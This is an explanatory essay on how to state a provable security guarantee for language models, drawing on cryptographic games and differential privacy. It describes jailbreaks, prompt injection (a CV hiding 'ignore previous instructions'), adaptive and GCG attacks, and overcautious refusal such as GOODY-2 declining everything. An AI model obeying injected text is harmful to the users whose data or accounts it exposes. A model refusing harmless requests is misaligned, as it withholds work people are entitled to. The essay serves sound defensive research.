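# What a provable security guarantee for a language model would need to state

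## What would it mean to prove that a language model is secure?

A security guarantee is a proved statement that no attacker in a defined class can make a system misbehave in a defined way with more than a stated probability. Cryptographers have written such guarantees for encryption schemes for decades, but very few exist for language models. Developers train the models to refuse certain requests, put filters around them, and test the result. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), most defences in use, including safety training, have no provable guarantee.

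### How the models work, and two ways to attack them

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given some text, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this many times to produce a chatbot's reply. The input text is called the prompt. It usually begins with a system prompt from the company running the service, which sets out the chatbot's job and rules and which users don't normally see. The user's message follows.

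*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) divides training into three stages. The model learns first from a large body of text, then from labelled examples, then from ranked outputs. Safety training, which teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, happens mostly in the later stages. Many services also run safety filters, separate classifiers that label a prompt or a response as harmful or safe.

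An agent is a model connected to software that carries out the model's output as commands, for instance to search the web, edit a file or send an email. Each command is a tool call, and its result goes back into the model's prompt.

A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to produce output its makers trained or configured it to refuse. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recounts a harmless example. Chris Bakke told a Watsonville Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree with anything the customer said and to end each reply by calling it a legally binding offer. He then asked for a 2024 Chevy Tahoe on a budget of one dollar, and the chatbot agreed to the sale.

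In a prompt injection, an attacker other than the user places instructions in content that the model reads on the user's behalf, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden an instruction in the CV to ignore previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

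The post's title refers to an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending the query and the user's text separately, so that the database engine never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because the system prompt, the recruiter's request and the CV all reach it as one sequence of tokens. Developers can train a model to prioritize some parts of the sequence, but that is a learned tendency. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and warns readers against any product whose seller claims to "stop" it.

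### A test and a guarantee

If a company tries a thousand known jailbreaks on its chatbot and all of them fail, it knows only that those attacks failed. A guarantee would mean that every attack of a given kind fails, including the ones nobody has thought of.

Testing alone cannot prove that a language model is secure. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>100</sup> different prompts of only 20 tokens. Ordinary product testing can rely on tiny samples because they resemble the customers, but attackers look for the exceptions and can reuse any they find.

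In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, covering several different techniques. They attacked each one adaptively, meaning that they designed the attack with knowledge of the defence. The published attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks raised them above 90% for most, and none of the twelve withstood the attacks. The original figures could be accurate and still be poor evidence of security, since they described fixed sets of old attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an empirical evaluation can never prove a defence robust and can at most show that strong attempts to break it failed.

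Their result covers twelve particular defences and does not rule out a better one. Some deployed systems have since done well under serious attack. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models, looking for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Developing an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested cost $58. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using the same tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

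That is useful to know about a model, but FAR.AI itself calls it "not a certificate of safety". The dollar figure measures the cost to a low-effort attacker using one toolkit, and for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers models released up to October 2025. Two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40 in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them, but the institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

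How much anyone can prove about a language model's security depends heavily on the claim. Unpredictable behaviour makes it hard to prove things about the model's text, but a proof can concern something narrower, such as small changes to a given input or the actions that the surrounding software will carry out. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* therefore seems too quick to conclude that language models are too unpredictable to permit security proofs and that only testing is possible.

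### Six blanks to fill

Take the claim "this chatbot cannot be jailbroken". It sounds like a guarantee. To become one it needs six things filled in: the system covered, the attacker's powers, the event that counts as a win for the attacker, a bound on the probability of that event, the assumptions behind the proof, and the usefulness that remains for honest users. With all six in place it would read roughly like this:

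> If assumptions *H* hold, then every attacker *A* with powers *P* has probability at most *ε* of causing event *W* against system *S*, and *S* still serves honest users at level *u* or better.

A security proof differs from a test report because it covers every attacker. If any term in the claim that a model is secure is left unspecified, the claim is either false or impossible to check.

"This chatbot" might mean the trained model alone, the model together with its system prompt and filters, or the version the company runs under the same name next month. If security depends on the filters, the claim is false of the model alone. This matters most when anyone can download the model and run it without the filters, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes fundamental limits on how far developers can safeguard such open-weight models. If the claim also covers next month's version,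 nobody can test it today.

A guarantee also needs to state the attacker's powers, which security researchers write down in a threat model. An attacker who is allowed to retrain the model can make it produce anything, so a claim of security against all attackers is false. If the company doesn't state the powers, it can dismiss each successful attack afterwards by saying that the attacker had too many tries or knew how the filter worked. Nasr and colleagues distinguish between attackers who have access to the model's internals, those who see its output probabilities, and those who see only its text. Villa and colleagues also record whether the attacker can tamper with the training data.

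A security claim also needs to define "jailbroken" by stating what counts as a successful attack. At the Chevrolet dealer, that could have been the chatbot promising to call everything legally binding, the chatbot agreeing to the price, or a car leaving the lot. Under FAR.AI's definition of a universal jailbreak, a prompt that extracts one harmful answer and fails on the rest doesn't count. Two honest testers using different definitions could therefore study the same model and report opposite results. If the company counts any answer it would have preferred the model not to give, its claim is almost certainly false, and if it counts only "serious" failures without saying which, the claim can't be checked.

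The word "cannot" sets the bound at zero. A language model typically gives every token a nonzero probability, so a system that samples from those probabilities will very occasionally produce almost any text. "Cannot" is therefore literally false unless something outside the model blocks the output. A small positive bound is more believable, but it has to apply to a stated number of attempts. If each attempt independently has a one-in-a-million chance of success, an attacker who makes a million attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − 10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or about 63%.

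Assumptions are easy to forget because they often seem too obvious to write down. A security claim with no assumptions fails, because somebody who breaks into the company's servers can swap the model for another. Unstated assumptions do more harm, because a reader can't tell when the proof has stopped applying. The main one to check for is that future attacks will resemble those in the test set, since a "guarantee" that relies on it adds nothing to the test result.

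Here is an invented version of the dealer's claim with every blank filled. The system is version 3 of the chatbot, plus ordinary code that compares each formal purchase offer with a price list before sending it. The attacker may type anything, for as long as they like, and knows how the code works, but can't alter the code or the list. The attacker wins if the system sends a formal offer below the listed price. The attacker's probability of winning is zero, assuming the code is correct and runs as written, the list is right, and no formal offer can bypass the check. In a trial with real customers, the chatbot handled 95% as many purchases as it did without the check.

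This claim is much narrower than the original. The chatbot might still swear at customers or write "legally binding" in the chat window. But an engineer could prove the security part, because the winning condition concerns something that ordinary code controls. The last part, about real customers, still has to be measured.

### The model that refuses everything

The guarantee needs the sixth blank, which covers usefulness. Without it, the best possible system would be a one-line program that ignores its input and prints a refusal. No attacker could get a harmful answer from that program, whatever they know and however often they try. The bound would be zero, and the proof would assume little beyond the program running as written.

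GOODY-2's *The world's most responsible AI model* advertises a satirical chatbot that declines to answer "What's 2+2?" on the ground that doing so would endorse a human-centric numerical system. The site claims that even bad actors will have no success with it. It lists GOODY-2's score as 0% on three question-answering benchmarks where GPT-4 scores between 77% and 79%.

Real defences can make a model refuse more harmless prompts. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) measured how often models refused 100 harmless prompts. Attaching a decoy image, with no other defence in place, raised refusals by Google's gemini-2.0-flash from 22% to 79%. Counting only blocked attacks would have missed this increase. But more security doesn't always make a model less useful. With the decoy image attached, adding one of the defences under study to claude-sonnet-4-6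 cut its refusals of harmless prompts from 62% to 22%, while only 5% of attacks succeeded.

It is better for a guarantee to state a separate minimum for usefulness, as the template above does, than to combine security and usefulness into one score. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) uses a weighted sum, *V* = (1 − *λ*)*Q* + *λR*, where *Q* measures security, *R* measures usefulness to users, and the developer picks *λ* between 0 and 1. This works for choosing among defences, but a useless system can still get a high total. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1. A system that refuses everything has *Q* = 1 and *R* = 0, and a decent defence might have *Q* = 0.9 and *R* = 0.8. For any *λ* below 1/9, the system that refuses everything gets the higher total.

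Villa and colleagues similarly treat security as separate from completeness, which is how the system behaves when nobody is attacking it. Completeness requires answers to be useful as well as correct. If a user asks "what is my next meeting?", replying that it is the one after the current meeting is correct but useless. They also argue that no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for general-purpose systems. If they are right, evidence that a general chatbot is useful will have to come from trials and benchmarks, even when its security has been proved.

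### No agreed definition

Researchers have not agreed on a standard definition of security for a language model. The organisers of *Foundations of Language Model Security*, a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2026 (NeurIPS, 2026), write that the field "still lacks shared formal definitions". For comparison, they cite differential privacy, a definition that limits how much any one person's data can affect what a computation reveals.

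Workshop organisers have a reason to stress how much is left to do, but they acknowledge that a few approaches have achieved provable security in specific settings. They complain that each approach is still engineered for one use, and that the solutions offering guarantees tend to make the system less useful. They say it is unclear whether that loss comes from current designs or would affect any secure system.

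Without a common definition of security, Villa and colleagues found it difficult to compare Progent and Conseca, two systems that use policies to restrict what an agent may do. Progent lets policies change in response to the user's prompts, while Conseca generates a policy for each task from context it treats as trusted. There are intuitive arguments for both designs, but no direct way to work out which one protects against more.

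## How does cryptography state a security claim, and has that form carried over to language models?

Until 1982, cryptographers worked roughly the way people defending language models do today. Someone proposed an encryption scheme, others attacked it, and users trusted it until an attack succeeded. That year Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined precisely what it means for encryption to keep a message private, which let people prove that a scheme met the definition. Cryptographers now usually write such definitions as security games. In a security game, an attacker interacts with an honest system under set rules and either wins or loses.

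### Choosing the winning condition

In the simplest kind of encryption, two people share a secret key. The sender uses the key to turn a message into a ciphertext, and the receiver uses the same key to turn it back. An eavesdropper sees the ciphertexts but doesn't have the key.

In a textbook chapter, *Symmetric Encryption*, Bellare and Rogaway reject several obvious ways to define a successful attack. Counting only key recovery is too narrow, because a scheme can protect its key and still leak messages. It is also too narrow to require that the attacker recover a whole message. Suppose an investor sends a broker a string of bits, each meaning "buy" or "sell" for one stock. An attacker who learns only the first bit knows what the investor is doing with the first stock, and one who learns the sum of the bits knows how many stocks the investor is buying. The definition also can't require that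 the attacker know nothing about the message, because attackers often know something in advance, such as that it is an English word.

The solution is to let the attacker choose two messages. The attacker then receives the encryption of one and has to tell which it was. If the scheme leaked the first bit, the sum, or anything else about a message, an attacker could choose two messages that differ in that respect and tell which one was encrypted.

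### The game, step by step

The standard game models a chosen-plaintext attack, in which the attacker can get the honest parties to encrypt messages of the attacker's choosing. It runs as follows:

1. An honest program, the challenger, generates a random key and flips a fair coin. The attacker sees neither.
2. The attacker sends the challenger any messages they like, one at a time, and gets back the encryption of each.
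3. The attacker sends two different messages of equal length. The challenger encrypts the first if the coin landed heads and the second if it landed tails, and returns the ciphertext.
4. The attacker may request more encryptions, even of the two messages just sent.
5. The attacker guesses how the coin landed, and wins if the guess is right.

Anyone can win half the time by guessing at random. Cryptographers therefore measure the attacker's advantage, which is how far the chance of winning exceeds that baseline:

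> Advantage = Pr[attacker wins] − 1/2

An attacker who is right 75% of the time has an advantage of 0.25. Some cryptographers use a scale twice as large. In lecture slides, Bellare defines advantage as the probability that the attacker answers "second message" when that is right, minus the probability that it gives the same answer when that is wrong. A perfect attacker therefore scores 1 rather than 1/2.

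The two messages must be equal in length to rule out a trivial win. A ciphertext normally reveals roughly how long the message is, so an attacker could otherwise submit a single word and a novel and win against almost any scheme. In stronger versions of the game, the attacker can also request decryptions of ciphertexts other than the challenge. Villa and colleagues include a similar exclusion in their game for AI systems, so that an attacker who controls all the training data can't win by training a model to say that elephants fly.

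The attacker knows the full encryption algorithm and lacks only the key and the coin flip. This follows Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Algorithms leak and are hard to replace, while users can change a key quickly. A random 128-bit key also has a measurable strength, since an attacker guessing it faces 2<sup>128</sup> possibilities. Nobody has a comparable measure for the secrecy of a system prompt or a filter's instructions, so neither can replace a key in a proof.

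The game exposes flaws in schemes that look sound, such as deterministic ones, in which the same message always produces the same ciphertext. *Security Against Chosen Plaintext Attacks* (Rosulek, 2021) gives an attack that works on every deterministic scheme. The attacker asks for the encryption of a message *x*, then submits *x* and a different message *y* as the challenge pair. If the challenge ciphertext matches the earlier one, the challenger encrypted *x*. Otherwise it encrypted *y*. The attacker wins every time without learning anything about the key. An investor who sends single "buy" or "sell" orders under such a scheme reveals which orders were the same. A secure scheme has to produce different ciphertexts when the same message is encrypted again, usually by using fresh randomness for each encryption.

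### How small is small enough?

Encryption can be perfect, with an attacker's advantage of exactly zero, only if the key is at least as long as all the data it protects. An attacker might guess a shorter key or search for it, so practical definitions consider only attackers with limited computing power and allow a tiny advantage.

One way to express "tiny" uses a security parameter, a number *n* that sets the strength of the scheme. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026) explains that a larger *n* gives longer keys, which are harder to break but slower to use. A function of *n* is negligible if it eventually drops below 1/*n*<sup>c</sup> for every constant *c*. For example, 2<sup>−*n*</sup> is negligible, but 1/*n*<sup>10</sup> is not. A scheme is secure if every attacker whose running time grows at most polynomially with *n* has a negligible advantage.

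This kind of asymptotic statement describes what happens as *n* grows and guarantees nothing about any particular key length. An advantage that stays at 1/2 until *n* reaches a million and equals 2<sup>−*n*</sup> from then on still counts as negligible. A concrete bound gives numbers instead, for instance that an attacker who runs for time *t* and makes *q* queries has an advantage of at most *ε*. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1997) compares four definitions of security against chosen-plaintext attack. Each implies the others asymptotically, but some are stronger than others once the security lost in deriving one from another is counted.

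Only the concrete form makes sense for a released language model. The model has a fixed size, and nobody knows of a setting that can be increased to make jailbreaks exponentially harder, so calling the attacker's advantage "negligible" would be meaningless.

### How one proof covers every attacker

Cryptographers can't examine every possible attacker, so they use a reduction, which is a proof that any successful attacker could be used to solve a problem believed to be hard. If the problem really is hard, no such attacker exists.

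Rosulek gives a short example that uses a pseudorandom function *F*, which takes a secret key *k* and an input *r* and returns a string of bits. Without the key, nobody can efficiently distinguish its outputs from random strings. To encrypt a message *m*, the sender picks a random *r* of *λ* bits and sends *r* together with *F*(*k*, *r*) ⊕ *m*, where ⊕ flips each bit of *m* wherever *F*(*k*, *r*) has a 1. The receiver, who also knows *k*, computes the same string and flips the bits back.

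The proof starts by replacing *F* with an enormous table of truly random strings. If this noticeably changed the attacker's success rate, one could distinguish *F* from the table by running the game repeatedly and counting the attacker's wins. By assumption, no efficient method can tell them apart, so the success rate hardly changes.

With the table in place, each new *r* selects a fresh random string. A message combined with a fresh random string is itself random, whatever the message was, so the attacker can only guess. The exception is a repeated *r*. The same string then masks two messages, and comparing the ciphertexts shows where the messages differ. With *q* encryptions, the chance of any repeat is at most *q*<sup>2</sup>/2<sup>*λ*+1</sup>. Altogether:

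> Advantage ≤ *d* + *q*<sup>2</sup>/2<sup>*λ*+1</sup>

Here *d* is the largest change in the success rate that swapping *F* for the table can cause. If *λ* is 128 and the users encrypt a trillion messages, the second term is about 1.5 × 10<sup>−15</sup>. If *λ* is 64 and they encrypt eight billion, a repeat is more likely than not and the second term exceeds 1, so the bound is worthless.

### What such a proof leaves out

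The scheme in the last example has a serious weakness, even though its proof is correct. An attacker who intercepts a ciphertext and flips one bit of its second part also flips the same bit of the decrypted message. In the investor's format, this changes "buy" to "sell" or "sell" to "buy", even if the attacker doesn't know which was sent. The winning condition covered learning about messages but not altering them, so protection against tampering needs a separate definition and proof.

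A real computer can also give an attacker information that the game doesn't include. If decryption takes slightly longer for some keys than for others, an attacker with a precise clock can learn about the key. Cryptographers call such leaks side channels. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) describes how researchers account for them in proofs by adding the leakage to the mathematical model. In one common model, the attacker sees which branches a program takes and which memory addresses it uses, and the researchers prove that neither depends on secret data. An attacker can still break the system through a leak they haven't modelled, such as the device's power consumption.

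The hardness assumption may also be false. Keeler and Smyth describe voting schemes that rely on ElGamal encryption, which is secure only if a certain problem about exponents is hard to solve. A known quantum algorithm solves that problem, so a large enough quantum computer would break the schemes. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newer post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. When an assumption fails, the reduction is still valid but no longer gives a reason to trust the scheme.

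Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes criticised this approach in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004). They thought the term "provable security" was misleading because the theorems are conditional, and preferred "reductionist" security. They also objected that many reductions are loose. A loose reduction might turn an attacker who needs one day into a solver that needs a million years. If experts already expected the problem to take that long, the proof doesn't rule out the attacker. Proofs can also be wrong. Bellare and Rogaway published a security proof for OAEP, a way of preparing messages for RSA encryption, in 1994, and Victor Shoup found a gap in it in 2001.

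Oded Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that Koblitz and Menezes's article rested on philosophical errors and misconceptions about theoretical cryptography. Cryptographers also have more practical answers. A concrete bound shows how loose a reduction is, and Bellare, Desai and colleagues were computing such bounds years before the criticism appeared. Proof assistants, which Barthe surveys, help catch faulty proofs by checking every logical step. Koblitz and Menezes were right that people read too much into these theorems, but that is a reason to state the assumptions and numerical bounds, not to abandon proofs.

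### Differential privacy

Developers already apply one definition in this style, differential privacy, to language models. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. It addresses the risk that a trained model reveals its training data, as language models do when they reproduce passages from it word for word.

Let *M* be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let *D* and *D*′ be two data sets that differ in one record. The procedure is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible trained models,

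> Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e<sup>*ε*</sup> · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

One record can therefore raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e<sup>*ε*</sup>, plus a small allowance *δ*. If *ε* and *δ* are both zero, a single record has no effect.

The definition can also be stated as a guessing game, which Villa and colleagues set out. The attacker chooses all the training data except one record and supplies two candidates for the remaining record. The developer picks one by coin flip, trains the model and gives it to the attacker, who guesses which candidate was used. The inequality holds exactly when, for every guessing strategy, the probability of guessing "second" when the second candidate was used is at most e<sup>*ε*</sup> times the probability of guessing "second" when the first was used, plus *δ*, and the same is true with the candidates swapped. With *ε* = 2 and a tiny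 *δ*, an attacker who guesses "second" 1% of the time when the first candidate was used can guess "second" at most 7.4% of the time when the second was used.

The limit on the overall success rate *s* follows from applying the inequality in both directions and averaging the results:

> *s* ≤ e<sup>*ε*</sup>(1 − *s*) + *δ*, so *s* ≤ (e<sup>*ε*</sup> + *δ*)/(e<sup>*ε*</sup> + 1)

For *ε* = 2 this gives 7.39/8.39, or about 88%, an advantage of 0.38. A cryptographer would consider an encryption scheme with that advantage broken. For *ε* = 0.1 the limit is about 52.5%.

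### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google language model with one billion parameters, trained from the start with differential privacy. The developers limited how much each training example could contribute to each update of the model's parameters, then added random noise to mask that contribution. They state a guarantee of *ε* ≤ 2.0 and *δ* ≤ 1.1 × 10<sup>−10</sup> for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

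This guarantee holds even against an attacker who can download the model, knows every other training sequence and has unlimited computing power. It therefore needs no hardness assumption, but it does assume that the noise is truly random and that the code works as intended.

The 88% limit applies to an attacker trying to tell whether a given sequence was in the data, because the developers compare training on a sequence with training on a blank in its place. In Villa and colleagues' version, the attacker has to choose between two sequences. Replacing one with the other takes two steps, first to a blank and then to the other sequence, which doubles *ε* to 4 and raises the limit to about 98%.

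The protection is much stronger against the leak people usually worry about. Suppose a ten-digit phone number appears in just one sequence, and a model trained without that sequence would print the number with probability 10<sup>−10</sup> in reply to a given prompt. VaultGemma would then print it in reply to the same prompt with probability at most 7.4 × 10<sup>−10</sup> + 1.1 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, which is less than one in a billion. An attacker may be able to tell that the sequence was in the data, but has almost no chance of extracting the number with that prompt.

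The protection made the model considerably less useful. VaultGemma scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while Google's Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 40%. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, VaultGemma scored 39% and Gemma 3 scored 61%. VaultGemma's developers consider it comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier.

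Protecting each 1,024-token sequence separately also gives weaker protection to information that appears in more than one sequence. A long document spans several sequences, and the developers' sampling could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counting as a separate unit. For seven identical sequences, *ε* adds up to 14, and the limit on the attacker's success rate rises above 99.9999%. Sinha and McKenna (2025) acknowledge in Google's announcement of VaultGemma that the model can generally supply a fact that appears in many sequences. They recommend protecting all of a user's data as one unit where developers can tell which data belongs to whom.

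This gap shows up in tests. Google's developers took about a million samples from the training data, gave VaultGemma 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorisation. Diwan, Wang and Alabi ran a similar test in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, using 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of them exactly on one try, and 9.8% with five tries at each. The two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which has no such protection, reproduced 10.9% on one try. Diwan and colleagues couldn't inspect VaultGemma's training data, so they don't know how often it contained these passages. Their result is compatible with the guarantee, which was not meant to cover text that appears in many sequences.

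### Does confidentiality make a model useless?

Villa and colleagues argue that protecting training data in this way is incompatible with a useful model. Their proof concerns a classifier that learns to label pictures as cats or dogs from *n* labelled examples. They assume that the classifier would learn equally well if the two labels were swapped throughout.

Start with correct labels and swap them one at a time. Let *a* be the best attacker's advantage in the guessing game. Each swap changes a single record, so it can change the probability of any given answer by at most 2*a*. After *n* swaps every label is reversed, and a classifier that used to be right with probability *p* now gives the originally correct answer with probability only 1 − *p*. The total change is 2*p* − 1, and it can't exceed 2*na*. Therefore:

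> *p* ≤ 1/2 + *na*

If *a* is negligible, as cryptographers normally require, then *na* is negligible too, and the classifier does hardly better than a coin flip.

The proof is sound, but at the values of *ε* that developers use, its bound exceeds 1 and so rules out nothing. This happens whenever *a* is larger than 1/(2*n*). With a million pictures, the threshold is *a* = 0.0000005, which corresponds to an *ε* of about 0.000002. At *ε* = 2, the advantage *a* can be as high as 0.38, so the bound exceeds 1 with only two pictures. Applying the differential-privacy inequality directly gives a somewhat tighter limit, but with a million pictures it still permits 99% accuracy at any *ε* above about 0.000005.

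Villa and colleagues proved that a model can't learn from data while hiding each record as thoroughly as encryption hides a message. A moderate *ε* still allows the model to learn what many records have in common, such as what cats look like, because that doesn't depend on any one photograph. The proof also assumes that the classifier starts with no prior knowledge. A model that had already learned about cats from public pictures could ignore the private ones entirely and still be useful.

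Villa and colleagues' concern is better founded for rare facts. If a useful and harmless fact appears in only one training sequence, differential privacy suppresses it just as it would a phone number. They call it overkill to treat every record as confidential, and would rather remove the confidential records before training, handle them separately, or block confidential output. All three options require identifying what is confidential, which they accept is another classification problem. A classifier that makes mistakes wouldn't give the guarantee that differential privacy does.

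Researchers in electronic voting had a similar dispute. According to Keeler and Smyth, ballot secrecy and the ability to verify a count had repeatedly seemed incompatible because the definitions of both properties were too strong. A scheme can have both when they are defined more carefully.

### Games that end in an equilibrium

Some research on language models uses "game" in the game-theory sense, where players pursue rewards. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) train two models against each other. The first rewrites harmful requests to get past the second's defences, and the second learns to refuse them while still answering harmless ones. A safety classifier's judgments determine the rewards.

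They prove that at equilibrium every reply the defending model could give is safe, whatever the prompt. In the equilibrium they use, the defender maximises its reward on every prompt, including prompts that the attacker would never choose. The proof assumes that a safe reply, such as a refusal, is always available. Only unsafe replies have a negative reward, so the defender never gives one.

The theorem resembles a security guarantee in covering all prompts, but its main assumption already contains most of the conclusion. If a model gives the best reply to every prompt, it can't be jailbroken. The proof doesn't use the attacker's half of the equilibrium. A reply counts as "safe" if it earns a reward of at least zero, so if the classifier sets that reward, a harmful reply that it wrongly scores at zero or above is safe by definition.

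Wen and colleagues acknowledge that finding an exact equilibrium is generally intractable for large language models. They approximate it by training the two models in turn, but the theorem gives no bound for a model that is only near equilibrium. On one set of adversarial prompts, training reduced the success rate of attacks on a seven-billion-parameter model from 36.5% to 2.3%. But in a test with multi-turn conversations, where the attacker had ten strategies for each harmful request, at least one strategy worked for 85.4% of the requests, compared with 94.9% before training.

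## What must the claim say about the attacker?

The rules of the encryption game list exactly what the attacker may do. A guarantee for a language model needs a similar list, and a single item on it can make a provable claim false. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by the access they require. With the least access, the attacker types into an application. With more access, they alter documents the model reads, then its internal activations, and finally its weights (the numbers learned in training) or its training data.

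### The user or a third party

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection. According to Nasr and colleagues, jailbreakers mostly want content that is dangerous to the public, while prompt injectors go after a particular user's private data, files or accounts.

If the attacker is a third party, a guarantee can refer to the user's honest request. For example, when a user asks an agent to summarise an email, the guarantee could state that nothing in the email affects which tools the agent calls. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and makes no honest request, so the guarantee has to define forbidden output in some other way. A third party also controls less of the prompt, so a claim may hold against someone who can write only the email but fail against someone who can write the whole conversation.

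### What the attacker can see

An attacker who sees only answers must use trial and error, but one who has the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt make a harmful reply more likely. GCG, a well-known attack of this kind, looks for a short string of tokens to add to a harmful request. According to Nasr and colleagues, it takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to find a string of 20 tokens. A hosted service could notice that many queries, but no one monitors those run on the attacker's own computer.

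Keeping a model's weights secret protects it less than it might seem. Nasr and colleagues find attacks like GCG unreliable against language models and generally recommend searching over ordinary text, which doesn't require the weights. Villa and colleagues report that attack strings found on one model can also work on others with a similar architecture. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on an open-weight model and send only the finished version to the hosted one, so limiting queries to the hosted model doesn't limit preparation.

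### What the attacker knows about the defence

A proof should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Random choices can still protect the system, but only if the attacker can't learn them in time.

Suppose a service has 20 filters, and for each filter the attacker has one prompt that gets past it and no other. If the service picks a filter at random for every query, each attempt has a 1 in 20 chance of success, and the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 64%. If the service picks one filter at launch and keeps it, the attacker is certain to succeed within 20 attempts by trying each prompt once. An attacker who runs the software on their own computer can see or choose the filter, and needs only one attempt.

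Some proofs depend on the attacker being ignorant. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models an attacker who disguises a harmful aim with a combination of techniques, such as role-play or metaphor. The defender divides a fixed budget among all pairs of aim and combination. In the simplest version, the probabilities of catching each pair can add up to no more than the budget. With ten equally likely aims, 1,000 combinations and a budget of 5, the attacker succeeds 99.95% of the time at equilibrium.

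Wu and colleagues then propose a defence that they prove optimal in their model. The defender fakes a weakness, for instance by accepting a malicious request and returning a harmless answer, and concentrates its effort on the combination that looks weakest. In the example, this cuts the attacker's success rate to 50%. But the proof assumes that the attacker believes the fake weakness is real. An attacker who knows about the trick can pick any other combination, where the defender has made no effort, and succeed every time.

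### Counting attempts

A bound on the probability that each query succeeds is of little use without a query budget, meaning a stated maximum number of attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability 0.01, an attacker who makes 500 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.993.

A security proof can often avoid assuming independence. The probability of at least one success is never more than the sum of the probabilities for the separate attempts. If each is at most *ε*, then for *q* attempts:

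> Pr[at least one success] ≤ *qε*

Keeping the total chance of a successful attack below 1% over 500 attempts requires an *ε* of at most 0.00002, or one in 50,000. This bound on each attempt has to hold even for an attacker who has read all the earlier answers. It does if it covers every possible prompt and the system makes fresh random choices each time. An average success rate on a test set isn't enough, because an attacker who has seen which prompts nearly worked will use that to choose the next one.

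Independence matters more when someone uses a measured success rate to predict the result of many attempts. Suppose 1% of single attempts succeed in a test with 100 harmful questions. If every question has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer on each independent attempt, 500 attempts at each question will succeed at least once on about 99 of them. If one question always gets a harmful answer and the other 99 never do, 500 attempts at each will still succeed on only one.

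The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests of an older Anthropic model by the security firm Gray Swan. Strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Repeated attempts helped the attacker, but less than they would have if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. In that case, the rates would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred.

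*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker assumption. It gives each harmful question its own success rate and treats attempts as independent only once the question is fixed. It also assumes that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For a large number of attempts *N*, the share of questions that have produced no harmful answer is then roughly proportional to *N*<sup>−*α*</sup>. The exponent *α* is small when many questions have success rates close to zero. If *α* is 0.5 and 40% of questions have produced no harmful answer after 100 attempts, about 4% will have produced none after 10,000.

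Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per question to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts, with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks after one attempt can reverse after more attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, simple random changes to the text worked less often on the first attempt than a more sophisticated attack, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

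Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the formula, arguing that the exponent drifts as *N* grows. Biroli also distinguishes altering the prompt again from requesting another answer to the same altered prompt. Some alterations hardly ever work, however many answers the attacker requests. Biroli's model implies that, for a given number of attempts, using a new alteration each time gives at least as high a chance of success as reusing alterations. A query budget should therefore specify whether it counts prompts or answers.

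Forecasts of this kind are not guarantees. Biroli excludes attacks such as GCG, in which each attempt builds on the results of earlier ones, but a guarantee against adaptive attackers has to cover them.

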